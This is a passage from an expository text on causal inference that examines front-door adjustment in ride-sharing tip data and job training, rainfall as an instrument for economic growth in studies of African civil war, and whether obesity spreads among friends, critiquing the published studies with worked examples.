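Bellemare and colleagues go beyond this when they suggest that Uber and Lyft might raise tips on shared rides by making sharing the default. Passengers who are more generous would then share cars, and the average tip on shared rides might well rise. But the data don't show how those passengers would react to sharing. Even if they didn't mind it, drivers as a group would gain nothing, since the same passengers already tip on their solo rides.

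Unmatched passengers may be imperfect stand-ins for matched ones, although the app has no obvious reason to match generous people more or less often than thrifty ones. Chicago's districts are large, and a wealthy corner of one may have better tippers but fewer people willing to share, and so fewer matches. Unmatched passengers may also tip a little more than they would on an ordinary solo ride because they are pleased to get one at a discount. Either possibility would make sharing look more harmful to tips than it is, so it would strengthen the conclusion that sharing itself has little effect on them. The fare is a more serious problem for this comparison.

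### The fare as a second route

Americans usually tip a percentage of the fare, and people who agree to share get a lower fare. If the lower fare reduces tips, X also affects Y through a second directed path, X → fare → Y, that doesn't go through M.

Bellemare and colleagues reply that the fare is a cause of X, not a mediator, because passengers see the prices of both services before choosing and those prices influence the choice. They therefore control for the fare in both regressions. They grant that the fare a passenger pays could also be seen as a result of her choice, but argue that any bias is probably very small when comparing rides at the same time and place. When they drop the fare from the regressions, the front-door estimate rises from 0.8 to 1.4 points, and they regard the conclusion as unchanged.

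This reply is right about the prices on the screen but not about the variable in the data. The city records only the fare that the passenger paid, and the same person on the same trip pays less if she agrees to share. The fare paid is therefore a mediator, even if it also plays other roles. Controlling for it is legitimate, but it changes the estimand to the effect of agreeing to share apart from the discount. A driver can use the 0.8 to judge whether a second passenger reduces his tips, but not to work out what he loses because the app offers a cheaper option at all.

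The published regressions allow a rough estimate of that loss. When the controls include time and place but not the fare, people who agreed to share were 8.1 points less likely to tip. Controlling for the fare as well reduces this to 6.3 points. The difference of 1.8 points is the fare gap, about $3.70 for rides at the same time and place, multiplied by the half a point that each extra dollar adds to the chance of a tip. If that half point is causal, agreeing to share lowers tipping by about 2.6 points, of which 0.8 comes from the match and 1.8 from the discount. The half point may overstate the causal effect, because better-off passengers may order more expensive cars and also tip more often. Even with an effect of 2.6 points, thrift would account for the other 5.5 of the 8.1 points, so the main conclusion holds, but the effect of agreeing to share would be about three times the headline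 estimate.

Bellemare and colleagues show with simulated data that the front-door method works with two mediators on separate routes, and that leaving one out can halve the estimate, from a true 0.5 to about 0.25. But the fare cannot be added to the formula as a second mediator using the city's data alone. Both prices on the screen affect the passenger's choice, and the fare she pays is one of them, which creates a back-door path from X to the fare. Blocking that path requires both prices, which Uber and Lyft have but the city's file does not include.

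Recent work relaxes the front-door criterion but doesn't remove the difficulty. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (Wu and Robeva, 2026) replaces Pearl's three conditions with two weaker ones, which allow some diagrams that his exclude. No back-door path from the cause to the mediators may be open, and once the mediators are held fixed, no path that starts with an arrow out of the cause may carry association to the outcome. For example, heavy traffic that nobody records might make a match more likely and the trip longer, and long trips might reduce tips. Then match ← traffic → trip length → tip is a back-door path that the cause doesn't block, so Pearl's conditions fail. Under the new conditions, the front-door formula is still valid if the researcher uses the match and the trip length together as mediators.

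Wu and Robeva also prove that one of Pearl's conditions, that the mediators lie on every directed path from cause to outcome, is necessary. In their proof, the cause affects the outcome only along a path that bypasses the mediators, so the front-door formula gives the same answer for every value of the cause. In Chicago, if the discount were the only reason that people who share tip less, the formula with the match as its mediator would give an effect of zero.

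### Smoking, tar and job training

Pearl's usual example of the front-door criterion is smoking. A gene might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to lung cancer, as some defenders of tobacco once argued. If smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and the gene has no effect on the tar except by making people smoke, then researchers can identify the effect of smoking from data on smoking, tar and cancer without measuring the gene.

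Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, lists reasons to doubt every part of this. Three come from the statistician David Freedman, who argued that the gene might affect tar deposits directly, that smoking might cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in the lungs of living people. Imbens, an economist, adds that a hazardous workplace might cause both tar deposits and cancer. In a popular book written with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl replied that he did not dispute Freedman's criticism of this example, since he was not a cancer specialist and would defer to those who were. Pearl and Mackenzie also suggest in the book that the front-door method might one day become "a serious competitor to randomized controlled trials".

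Imbens finds these two positions hard to reconcile, and he has a point. Pearl can separate the mathematics from the judgement about tar, and the formula is correct whether or not the diagram is. But any claim that the formula can compete with randomised trials depends on how often real situations satisfy its conditions. David Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote in 1995 that situations where one could confidently assume that the hidden cause has no direct effect on the mediator "seem likely to be exceptional". Imbens knew of no application of the formula in economics when he wrote.

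The Chicago study answers part of this criticism. A company's software produces the mediator from the time, the place and the supply of passengers, so nobody has to guess how it arises. Bellemare and colleagues expect the method to be useful wherever people choose something and a process unrelated to their motives then decides whether the choice takes effect. One of their examples, from the economist Peter Hull, is the effect of a criminal record on getting a job, with the employer's background check as the mediator. Background checks miss some real records and report some false ones. If those errors are random, the formula would apply to people with and without a record, since some in each group pass the check and others fail.

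They also report simulations in which the hidden cause affects the mediator. When that effect is weak, the front-door estimate is still closer to the truth than the naive one. Once the hidden cause affects the mediator about twice as strongly as it affects the treatment, the naive estimate is closer.

Comparing the method with an experiment on the same people is a better test than a simulation. Glynn and Kashin did this in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators* for an American job training programme under the Job Training Partnership Act. Their benchmark came from the U.S. Department of Labor's *The National JTPA Study* (1993), which randomly assigned some applicants to a control group and reported the programme's effects on earnings after 18 months. The cause is signing up, the mediator is showing up for the training, and the outcome is earnings over the following 18 months. Of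 the men who signed up and were accepted, 42.7% never enrolled.

Glynn and Kashin compared the men who showed up for training with the men who didn't, without using the control group. The men who showed up earned about $2,400 more, and multiplying this by the 57.3% who showed up gives an estimated effect of $1,375. Glynn and Kashin expected this to be too high, since people who turn up for training are probably more disciplined. The estimate was somewhat higher than the experimental result but inside its 95% confidence interval. They then subtracted the difference in the two groups' earnings before the programme, which lowered the estimate to $1,345, slightly closer to the experimental result.

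They also compared the front-door method with the standard one for men who were or had been married. The standard method adjusts for background variables and uses people who were eligible but hadn't signed up as the comparison group. The front-door estimates were closer to the experiment's result whichever variables they included. The standard estimates were too low without data on past earnings and too high with them.

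Imbens doesn't accept this as a credible example of the criterion, because Glynn and Kashin say that its assumptions don't hold for job training. They do say so, but the comparison was meant to show how the methods perform when their assumptions fail. Their companion article, *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), derives formulas for each method's error in that situation and argues that the front-door method can still be the better choice. A researcher without an experiment has to choose between two imperfect comparisons, and men who signed up but stayed away may resemble the trainees more than men who never signed up do. The success in one programme is still modest evidence, since a confidence interval can contain fairly inaccurate estimates.

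In *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, Glynn and Kashin also tested whether Florida's early voting programme increased turnout in 2008 among people who had voted early in 2006. The mediator was voting early in 2008, and they report that the plain front-door estimates were "implausibly large". Everyone who votes early has voted, while the people who don't vote early include everyone who stayed at home, so comparing the two groups mostly measures who wanted to vote in the first place. To get usable figures, Glynn and Kashin had to subtract the same comparison among people who had voted by post or on election day in 2006, assuming that none of them voted in 2008 only because early voting was available.

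## Rainfall, income and civil war

The front-door method needs a measured step between the cause and the outcome. Chicago's ride-matching software supplied one, but economists who study whether poverty leads to civil war have no equivalent. Poor countries have more civil wars, but war also destroys farms and trade, investors pull out when they expect fighting, and bad government can cause both a slump and a rebellion. Nobody has good measures of all these factors. Researchers have therefore looked for something that affects economic growth for reasons unrelated to war, and in Africa the obvious candidate is rainfall.

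Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. In the median African country farmers irrigated only 1% of cropland, so a dry year usually meant a poor harvest and lower national income. Miguel and colleagues counted a country as in conflict in any year when fighting between its government and an organised opponent killed at least 25 people, which happened in 27% of their 743 yearly observations. They estimated that a five-percentage-point fall in economic growth raises the chance of conflict the following year by more than 12 percentage points.

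They describe this as an increase of one-half in their abstract and "more than one-half" in their introduction. Their coefficient, 2.55 points of risk for each point of growth, gives 47% of the average risk, so "nearly half" is right. Miguel later gave a lower figure, up to 10 points, in *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research.

### What makes rainfall an instrument

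Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument. Pearl, in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, published in 1995, credits the method to Sewall Wright, the geneticist of the guinea pig diagrams, who devised it in 1928 to help economists with supply and demand. The diagram for this case is:

Rain → growth → conflict, growth ← U → conflict

U stands for everything unmeasured that affects both growth and conflict. Rain is an instrument under three conditions:

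- Relevance. Rain affects growth.
- No common cause. Nothing unmeasured links rain to conflict from behind, as a shared trend would.
- Exclusion. Rain affects conflict only through growth.

Researchers can confirm relevance using rainfall records and national accounts. In Miguel and colleagues' regressions, 10% more rain than the year before was associated with about half a percentage point more economic growth that year and a further 0.3 points the next. The other two conditions require certain arrows to be absent from the causal diagram, and a case for them has to come mostly from knowledge of weather and war.

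Even if all three assumptions hold, do-calculus cannot identify the effect of growth on conflict. Nothing in the diagram affects rain, so the exchange rule gives P(growth | do(rain)) = P(growth | rain) and P(conflict | do(rain)) = P(conflict | rain). Researchers can therefore estimate the effects of rain on both variables from the records. The rule doesn't apply to growth, because the back-door path from growth to conflict through U stays open even if rain is held fixed. Because the rules are complete, a longer sequence of steps would not identify the effect either.

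Suppose half of all countries slump in drought years and at no other time, and go to war whenever they slump. The other half never slump and have always been at peace, so nobody knows whether a slump would lead them to war. If every country slumped, there could be war in all of them or in only half. The existing records would be identical in either case, however many years they covered.

### What extra assumptions add

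The usual way forward is to assume that the effects are linear and the same for everyone. Write conflict risk as y = bx + u, where x is growth and u is everything else, and measure each variable from its average. Multiplying by the instrument z and averaging gives E[zy] = b·E[zx] + E[zu]. The last term is zero if rain has nothing to do with the other causes of conflict, so:

b = E[zy] / E[zx]

The estimated effect of growth on conflict is the effect of rain on conflict divided by the effect of rain on growth. If a drought cuts growth by 2 points and raises the risk of conflict by 3, each lost point of growth raises the risk by 1.5 points. In the published regressions, ten per cent more rain raised growth by 0.49 points and lowered the risk of conflict a year later by 1.22 points, which gives a rough estimate of about 2.5. The estimate of 2.55 comes from a fuller calculation that uses two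 years of rain together.

The assumption is strong. It requires the tenth percentage point of lost growth to raise the risk of civil war as much as the first, and a slump to have the same effect in Botswana as in Somalia.

Imbens and his fellow economist Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 that a weaker assumption gives a narrower answer. Swanson, Hernán and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Identification of the Average Treatment Effect Using Instrumental Variables*, review this result and many related ones. It sorts cases by how the cause responds to the instrument, much as the study of police stops sorted encounters. For drought and slumps the types are:

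| Type | In a wet year | In a drought year |
|---|---|---|
| Always slumps | Slump | Slump |
| Never slumps | No slump | No slump |
| Moved by drought | No slump | Slump |
| Contrary | Slump | No slump |

Monotonicity, which the police study assumed about officers, here means that drought never prevents a slump. It could fail for a grain exporter that earns more when drought ruins its neighbours' harvests. If it holds, the same ratio gives the average effect of a slump among countries that drought pushes into one. Economists call this the local average treatment effect. It excludes oil exporters whose economies barely depend on the weather. It also describes slumps that start on farms, and a slump that begins with a debt crisis may have different consequences.

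The following invented figures, per 100 countries, show the difference between an effect for some countries and an effect for all:

| | Slump, war | Slump, peace | No slump, war | No slump, peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet year | 10 | 10 | 16 | 64 |
| Drought year | 22 | 28 | 10 | 40 |

Drought raises the number of slumps from 20 to 50 and the number of wars from 26 to 32. If drought never prevents a slump, it pushes 30 countries into one, and those 30 account for all six extra wars. A slump therefore raises the risk of war in those countries by 6/30, or 20 percentage points.

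Without linearity or monotonicity, the table still limits the effect over all 100 countries. If drought strikes at random, the countries it strikes are a fair sample, and the reasoning that gave a range for the training programme applies to each row. The drought row implies that between 22 and 72 countries would be at war if every country slumped, and the wet row implies that between 16 and 36 would be if none did. The effect of a slump therefore lies between 22 − 36 = −14 points and 72 − 16 = +56. This range includes zero, so it doesn't show whether slumps cause wars, and assuming monotonicity wouldn't narrow it.

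In some tables a more thorough calculation gives a narrower range. Balke and Pearl set out the method in 1994 in *Counterfactual Probabilities*. A slump can respond to drought in four ways, and war can respond to a slump in four ways, which makes 16 types of country. Each observed share is the sum of the shares of some of these types. A computer finds the smallest and largest effects that any mix of types could produce while matching all the observed shares. These are the Balke-Pearl bounds, which are sharp. They still hold only if the exclusion condition is met and the instrument shares no cause with the outcome.

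Balke and Pearl give the invented example of an antacid whose maker mails free samples to random households. People who take it get ulcers more often than people who don't (50% against 26%), yet the bounds show that taking it lowers the risk of an ulcer by 15 to 23 percentage points. The ratio formula gives an impossible result on the same figures. Households that received a sample used the antacid less (31% against 64%) and had more ulcers (81% against 36%), so the ratio is 45/−33, a fall of 136 points in a probability. At least one of the formula's assumptions must be false, and in this example many households use the antacid only if they are not sent a sample.

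### A test that can reject an instrument

Pearl showed in his 1995 paper that data can sometimes expose a bad instrument. Suppose drought affects war only through slumps, and consider the countries that avoid a slump. Each country would either be at war without a slump or be at peace without one. The share at peace without a slump in wet years can't exceed the share of all countries that would be at peace without a slump. Likewise, the share at war without a slump in drought years can't exceed the share that would be at war without one. Those two groups don't overlap, so the observed shares can't add up to more than 100%:

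P(peace, no slump | wet) + P(war, no slump | drought) ≤ 1

The same holds with war and peace exchanged, and for slumps, which makes four inequalities when every variable has two values. The general form, the instrumental inequality, says that for every value x of the cause:

Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1

If 60% of countries in wet years were at peace with no slump, and 55% in drought years were at war with no slump, drought would have to affect war other than through a slump, or something else would have to link drought and war. The Berkeley admissions counts easily passed a test of the same form, with sex in place of rain and department in place of growth.

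Satisfying the inequality is only weak evidence that rainfall is a valid instrument. The largest of the four sums in the invented table is 64% + 10% = 74%, which leaves room for a considerable direct effect of drought on war. In *Instrumentality Tests Revisited*, Bonet also constructs figures for an instrument with three values that satisfy the inequality although no valid instrument could have produced them.

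Even this test cannot be used on the African data, because growth varies continuously. Pearl conjectured that no test exists in that case, and Gunsilius (2018) proved it in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*. With no restriction on the functions relating the variables, any pattern of rain, growth and conflict could come from a valid instrument. Gunsilius also shows that mild restrictions, such as requiring conflict to respond to growth without sudden jumps, make tests possible in principle. Sorting growth into "slump" and "no slump" does not solve the problem, because a drought could then affect war by making a slump deeper, and a valid instrument might fail the test.

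### When drought has another route to war

If rainfall affects conflict by a route other than growth, the estimate of growth's effect is biased. Suppose a drought cuts growth by 2 points and raises the risk of conflict by 3. The estimate is then 3/2 = 1.5 points of risk per point of growth lost. If 1 of those 3 points comes from something other than growth, the true effect is 2/2 = 1.0, and the estimate is 50% too high. In general, the error is the instrument's direct effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the cause, so the same direct effect produces a larger error when the instrument is weak.

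Rain is a weak instrument for African growth. Its F-statistic, the usual measure of strength, was 4.5 with controls for country and time trend, and econometricians often ask for at least 10. If 10% more rain lowered the risk of conflict by half a point through a route other than growth, the rough ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.5. Sampling error is also large. The conventional 95% interval for the effect of a five-point fall in growth runs from about 2 to 23 points of extra conflict risk, and even that interval is unreliable with a weak instrument.

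Another warning sign is that an ordinary regression of conflict on growth shows almost no relationship. Miguel and colleagues suspect that errors in African income statistics push this estimate toward zero, which is plausible. They also note, crediting Imbens, that the same statistics may understate the damage drought does to growth, in which case the ratio would divide by too small a number and come out too large.

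Miguel and colleagues themselves discuss three other routes from rainfall to conflict. Floods might wash out roads and keep troops from reaching rebels, but that would make rain look more dangerous, so their estimate would be too low. Rain might also make it harder for the two sides to fight, which would make the estimate too high. They checked this against World Bank figures on usable roads and found no significant link with rainfall, but the standard error was five times the size of the estimated link, so the check could have missed a large effect. Dry years may also be hot years, and heat may raise tempers. They reply that conflict follows rain by a year, which leaves time for people to calm down.

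That last reply covers only part of their evidence. For wars with at least 1,000 deaths a year, and for the outbreak of new conflicts, the larger estimates are for growth in the same year. The data can't reliably separate the effects of growth in the same year and the year before, so the timing is weak evidence for either side. Miguel and colleagues grant that they cannot rule out an effect of rain on conflict that is independent of growth, though they expect it to be minor.

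The best-known evidence against the exclusion condition comes from India. Duflo and Pande, in *Dams*, found that large irrigation dams raise farm output in the districts downstream and make it less vulnerable to rainfall. Sarsons (2015), in *Rainfall and conflict*, used these districts to test the condition. If drought causes riots only by lowering incomes, weakening its effect on incomes should weaken its effect on riots in proportion. In the invented drought, a dam that cut the loss of growth from 2 points to 0.5 should cut the extra risk from 3 points to 0.75. Sarsons found that incomes downstream were much less sensitive to rain, but rainfall predicted riots between religious groups there as strongly as elsewhere.

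So rain must have reached those riots in some other way. A World Bank blog post notes that bad weather makes it harder to assemble a large crowd. Bad weather may also cause people to move. *The Effects of Weather-Induced Migration on Sons of the Soil Riots* (2015) uses weather in migrants' home areas as an instrument for migration within India, and finds that migration increases riots. If drought sends people from unprotected districts into protected ones, riots downstream may still have an economic cause in the migrants' lost income, and the district's own income would then be the wrong variable to divide by.

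The migration study and the income studies also undermine each other, because each relies on the assumption that weather affects violence only through the variable it studies. In *Rain, Rain, Go Away*, Mellon (2025) generalizes this objection by searching the published literature for everything that researchers have linked to weather and treating each item as a possible second route. Mellon found 194 such variables in a review of 289 studies, up from 137 in an earlier draft discussed in the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020). Mellon then estimated how large the effects through these routes would have to be to overturn published results, and found that many were large enough.

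A variable on the list of 194 does not violate the exclusion condition if it has no influence on civil war, or if rain affects it only through income. Lower farm wages after a drought, for example, are part of the effect that Miguel and colleagues wanted to measure. A critic of their study has to name a variable that rain changes directly and that also leads to war, as crowds and migration might, and then estimate the size of its effect. Given the list, though, researchers can no longer defend the exclusion condition by saying that they cannot think of another route from rain to war.

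### Later estimates

Other critics doubt that dry years bring war at all. Miguel and colleagues measured rain by its change from one year to the next, and the economist Antonio Ciccone objected that rainfall tends to return to its average. If a country gets 1,400 millimetres after years of 1,000, then 1,000 again, this measure records a fall of 29%, though rainfall is back to normal. In his 2011 comment *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, which has the same title as the original article, Ciccone traced the original correlation mainly to unusually wet years two years before the fighting. If drought were the cause, the correlation should have come from dry years just before the fighting.

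Satyanath and Miguel (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their findings survive when they use the level of rainfall as the instrument, and that Ciccone gives no theoretical reason to prefer levels. The theoretical point is fair, since growth might respond to either levels or changes. But the 2004 article had already reported that with rainfall levels the estimates were still negative, though not always statistically significant, so the result depends partly on the choice of measure. Satyanath and Miguel add that the link between rain and growth has weakened since 2000. This makes rainfall a poor instrument for later years, so newer data cannot easily settle the argument.

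Rain can also fail the condition about common causes, because neighbouring places get similar weather and share political trends. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows by simulation that standard tests on such data can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. Miguel and colleagues guarded against this by allowing each country its own trend and by checking whether next year's rain "predicts" this year's conflict. That estimate was zero, as it should be. Its standard error was about as large as the main result's, so the check rules out a false effect as large as the main result, but not one half that size.

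The most direct support for the income route comes from Indonesia. Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2020), in *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, find that low rainfall in the growing season cuts farm output and increases conflict, and that the link between rain and conflict is weaker in districts with irrigation. Hydropower dams, whose location probably depends on politics in much the same way, do not weaken the link. Sarsons looked for the same pattern in India and did not find it. Both results can be right, because quarrels over water or land depend on the harvest in a way that religious riots need not.

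For Africa between 1981 and 1999, the data give moderate support to the claim that declines in rainfall were followed by more conflict, and weaker support to the claim that lost income was the reason. The size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimate that a five-point fall in growth raises the risk of war by nearly half is valid only if rainfall affected war solely through income, and it applies to slumps that begin with bad harvests in countries that depend on rain. Miguel and colleagues suggested that donors pay for public works in bad years to keep young men from joining militias. That policy depends on lost income being a cause of conflict, and a trial offering such work in randomly chosen drought-hit districts would test it without using rainfall as an instrument.

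## Whether obesity spreads among friends

Rainfall was attractive as an instrument because a country's politics don't affect it. Friendships lack this advantage because people choose their friends, and tend to choose people like themselves. Friends may gain weight together for at least three reasons. One friend may have influenced the other, which researchers call contagion. They may have become friends because they were already alike, which is called homophily. Or something near both of them, such as a new fast-food restaurant, may have changed both their weights.

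Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, argued that contagion plays an important part in the spread of obesity. They used the Framingham Heart Study, which has examined families from a Massachusetts town every few years since 1948. Participants named a close friend who could help staff find them if they moved away. Christakis and Fowler computerised these handwritten records, which also listed relatives, to build a network of 12,067 people observed between 1971 and 2003.

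Christakis and Fowler counted people as obese if their body-mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was 30 or more. If a friend a person had named became obese between two examinations, the person's own chance of becoming obese was 57% higher. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 123%, partly because fewer than half of the 5,124 people they analysed had a friend in the study. The increase was 40% for a sibling and 37% for a spouse, and they found no increase for a next-door neighbour.

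### Who named whom

Christakis and Fowler predicted each person's obesity at one examination from the person's age, sex, education and obesity at the previous examination, and from a friend's obesity at both examinations. The person's earlier obesity stands in for genes and upbringing, and the friend's earlier obesity allows for heavy people befriending one another. They attributed any remaining link between the two friends' current obesity to influence or to an event that affected both at once.

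To separate imitation from shared surroundings, Christakis and Fowler used the direction of friendship. Ann may name Ben as her friend although Ben names someone else. If a new restaurant made them both gain weight, it should not matter who named whom. But if people imitate those they look up to, Ben should affect Ann more than Ann affects Ben. When two people had named each other, one friend's obesity was associated with a 171% higher risk for the other. When only one had named the other, they found no significant relationship between the namer's obesity and the named person's risk.

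This is a clever argument against shared surroundings, but the numbers behind it are less decisive than they look. A significant result in one direction and an insignificant one in the other do not establish that the two differ. In *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, Fowler and Christakis (2008) repeated the analysis on Add Health, a national survey of American adolescents. When an adolescent had named someone as a friend, each extra point in the friend's BMI was associated with an extra 0.033 points in the adolescent's own. When the friend had named the adolescent instead, the figure was 0.002. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.014, so the difference between them is only about one and a half times its own standard error.

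Distance gives better evidence against a shared local cause such as a restaurant. In the Framingham study, weights were as closely related among the sixth of friends and relatives who lived farthest apart, 471 miles on average, as among those who lived nearest each other. But people keep their tastes when they move, so distance does not rule out homophily.

### The path through the friendship

The strongest objection came from two statisticians. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, drew a diagram with two people in it. Its central part is:

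Ben's earlier weight → Ann's weight now

Ben's earlier weight ← Ben's traits → friendship ← Ann's traits → Ann's weight now

The first line represents contagion. In the second, "traits" stands for everything lasting and unmeasured that affects both a person's weight and whom they befriend. Friendship is a collider there. A study of friends includes only pairs who are friends, and this selection opens the path, as selecting on recorded stops did in the police data.

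An invented example shows the size of the problem. Half of all adults have sedentary tastes, which raise the risk of becoming obese between two examinations from 10% to 30%. Nobody influences anybody. Four friendships in five join people with the same tastes. Take 1,000 pairs in which neither friend is obese at the start:

| Who has sedentary tastes | Pairs | Ben becomes obese | Of these, Ann does too | Ben does not | Of these, Ann does |
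|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 400 | 120 | 36 | 280 | 84 |
| Only Ben | 100 | 30 | 3 | 70 | 7 |
| Only Ann | 100 | 10 | 3 | 90 | 27 |
| Neither | 400 | 40 | 4 | 360 | 36 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 200 | 46 (23%) | 800 | 154 (19.25%) |

Ann is about 19% more likely to become obese if Ben does, although he has no effect on her. Controlling for earlier obesity changes nothing, because nobody was obese at the start. More generally, past weight only roughly indicates the traits that influenced it, and those traits continue to affect weight after the first examination.

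Such data don't identify the effect of Ben on Ann. Suppose instead that tastes play no part in friendship or weight, and that Ben's becoming obese really does raise Ann's risk from 19.25% to 23%. A researcher who had not measured tastes would see the same totals. Shalizi and Thomas show that the effect is still not identified if we add a third person to the diagram or let the traits or the friendship change over time. Assuming that every relationship is linear doesn't identify it either, although that assumption was enough in the rainfall study.

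They then tested the argument from direction by simulation. They created 400 people with a hidden trait, let similar people become acquainted, and had each name one friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the range. Weight depended on the trait along a curve, and nobody influenced anyone. Named friends were more average than the people who named them, so the two groups lay on parts of the curve with different slopes, and the regression slopes differed too. The named friend seemed to have more influence than the namer in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased comparison. Mutual friends seemed to influence each other most, as in Framingham.

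Christakis and Fowler (2011) replied in *Social Contagion Theory* that the simulation depends on two conditions: a systematic difference between those who influence and those who are influenced, and a relationship that varies along the trait. They argued that neither is likely to hold to a large extent in real networks. They also cited simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends by an unobserved trait and the regression still detected influence reliably. The two sets of simulations give different results because they assume different societies, and neither shows which one Framingham resembles.

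Shalizi and Thomas point out that the path would close if researchers measured either the traits that affect weight or the traits that affect friendship. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains why even one set is hard to obtain. In its example, two students become friends because both have recently been injured, and their weights change for the same reason. A researcher would have to think of injuries and every other such trait in advance, and then pay to record them all.

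Another approach is to compare two relationships with the same homophily but different influence, as Felix Elwert and Christakis did with men's current wives and ex-wives. A man presumably chose both in similar ways, but an ex-wife should no longer have much effect on him, so a stronger association with the current wife is a sign of influence. The method depends on homophily being equal in the two marriages, which a critic could reasonably doubt, since one of them ended.

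### Acne, headaches and height

Another way to check a method is to apply it where the true effect should be zero. Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, did this with between 4,300 and 5,400 adolescents from Add Health, controlling for each adolescent's own earlier condition and the friend's:

| Outcome | Apparent effect of a friend | 95% confidence interval |
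|---|---|---|
| Acne | Odds multiplied by 1.62 | 0.91 to 2.89 |
| Headaches | Odds multiplied by 1.47 | 0.93 to 2.33 |
| Height | 0.18 units per unit of the friend's height | 0.15 to 0.26 |

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher found that all three estimates became smaller and statistically insignificant once they controlled for the adolescents' surroundings. They concluded that researchers should be cautious about attributing similar health among friends to influence.

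Christakis and Fowler answered that the results for acne and headaches were not statistically significant at the usual level, since both confidence intervals include 1, and that the effects were much smaller than those for obesity. They added that even these conditions could conceivably spread between friends to some extent. The adolescents reported their own conditions, so a friend's complaints might make someone readier to report a headache, and a friend's advice might clear up someone's acne. Friends who share smoking habits or sports might even affect each other's growth.

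The reply works well for acne and headaches but badly for height. The interval for height is far from zero. Taken at face value, the estimate also implies that height is about five times as contagious as BMI was in Fowler and Christakis's own analysis of the same survey, though the two regressions are not identical. Friends' habits could hardly affect adolescents' height that much. More likely, friends share backgrounds or grow at the same ages. The test shows that this kind of regression can indicate contagion where there is almost certainly none, but it doesn't show that the Framingham result is wrong.

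### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

If an unmeasured trait can always explain a result, it helps to know how strong that trait would have to be. In a sensitivity analysis, researchers assume such a trait, vary its strength, and calculate the point at which the estimated effect would disappear. Knox and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated the effect of race on police use of force for every possible share of discriminatory stops.

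The invented friends can serve for Framingham too. Keep the average risk at 20%, let half of all people have the trait, and assume again that nobody influences anybody. The table gives the number of times riskier the trait must make obesity to produce a given association between friends:

| Friendships that join people alike in the trait | To produce the estimated 57% | To produce the lower limit of 6% |
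|---|---|---|
| Four in five | 10.5 times | 1.8 times |
| All | 4.6 times | 1.6 times |

A trait would have to be very powerful to account for the full 57% association, since its effect must go beyond what past weight already captures. A much weaker trait would be enough if the true association were 6%, which is consistent with the Framingham data. The figures would change if the trait were rarer or the average risk were different. Several weak traits can together have the effect of a strong one, and shared surroundings can add to that effect.

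The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele applied a formal analysis of this kind to the published studies. Christakis and Fowler report that he found the effects for obesity and for giving up smoking "reasonably robust" to hidden homophily or shared surroundings, and the effects for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. Modest confounding could easily explain the effects for acne, headaches and height. VanderWeele's analysis is the best answer to Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, because it explains how the same method could be wrong about height and still be roughly right about obesity.

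Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a trait would have to be to explain the apparent spread of obesity among friends. Someone still has to judge from other knowledge whether such a trait exists, so the method doesn't overturn Shalizi and Thomas's result. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the analysis is sound.

### Companions and places that people did not choose

An experimenter could remove the problem by assigning friends at random. In the diagram, this deletes the arrows from Ann's and Ben's traits into friendship, so the friendship is no longer a collider. The United States Air Force Academy comes close to this by assigning students at random to squadrons of about 30, after spreading groups such as women and recruited athletes evenly across squadrons. Squadron members live in adjacent rooms and eat and play sports together.

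Carrell, Hoekstra and West (2010), in *Is Poor Fitness Contagious?*, followed 3,487 of these students between 2001 and 2005. They measured the fitness of each student's companions using tests the companions had taken in high school. Neither the academy nor the student could have affected those scores, because the companions had not yet arrived or met the student. Using earlier scores also avoids the problem that friends influence each other at the same time, which puts a loop in the causal diagram, as price and quantity do in a market.

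If all of a student's companions had been one standard deviation fitter in high school, the student's own college fitness score would have been 0.165 standard deviations higher. The same improvement in the student's own high school score went with a gain of 0.434 standard deviations, so companions' fitness mattered nearly 40% as much as the student's own. For failing the academy's fitness requirements, it mattered about 70% as much.

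These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was in practice, because squadrons differed by far less than a full standard deviation of individual fitness. Their averages varied by only 0.18 standard deviations. Moving a student from an average squadron to one that was fitter by that amount would raise their score by about 0.03 standard deviations. The effect came mostly from the least fit companions. If half of a student's squadron came from the bottom fifth of high school scores instead of the middle, their risk of failing the requirements would rise by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 9%.

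Carrell and colleagues had no data on BMI, so their study is about fitness, and their students were fitter than most people their age. They mention a study of weight by Yakusheva and colleagues, in which college roommates were assigned at random. Men with heavier roommates gained no more weight than others, and women with heavier roommates lost weight. Influence on exercise therefore seems well supported, at least where people train and eat together, but the evidence on weight is mixed.

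The army posts soldiers and their families to installations in counties with different obesity rates, though it doesn't assign their companions. The economists Ashlesha Datar and Nancy Nicosia studied 1,314 parents and 1,111 children at 38 installations. According to a University of Southern California news release, moving from a typical county to one where 38% of adults were obese would raise a parent's chance of obesity by 25% and a child's chance of being overweight or obese by 19%. Moving to a county where 21% were obese would lower the parent's chance by 29% and the child's by 23%. The link was concentrated among families who lived off base and those who had been there longer.

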